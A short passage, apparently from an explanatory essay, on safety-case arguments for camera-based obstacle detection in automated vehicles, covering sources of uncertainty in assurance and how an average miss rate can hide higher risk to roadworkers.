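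Burton and colleagues take a reflective approach, examining the assurance argument itself for sources of uncertainty. The uncertainty may come from the complexity of the road, the behaviour of the network or the evidence about either, and each source needs a different response. More test images reduce sampling error, for example, but don't help if nobody has defined what counts as a pedestrian. Burton and colleagues claim only that their proposed extensions to conventional assurance may partly close the gaps. Burton and Herd (2023) describe a continuing debate over whether a convincing safety argument is possible for camera-based obstacle detection in automated vehicles.

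A sound technical argument can also omit who bears the risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) recommends assessing safety together with ethical issues such as privacy and equity, across the whole system and not just its learned component. If SMIRK ran in real cars, it could have an acceptable average miss rate but miss roadworkers much more often. Its developers would then have to reduce that risk or justify it to the roadworkers.
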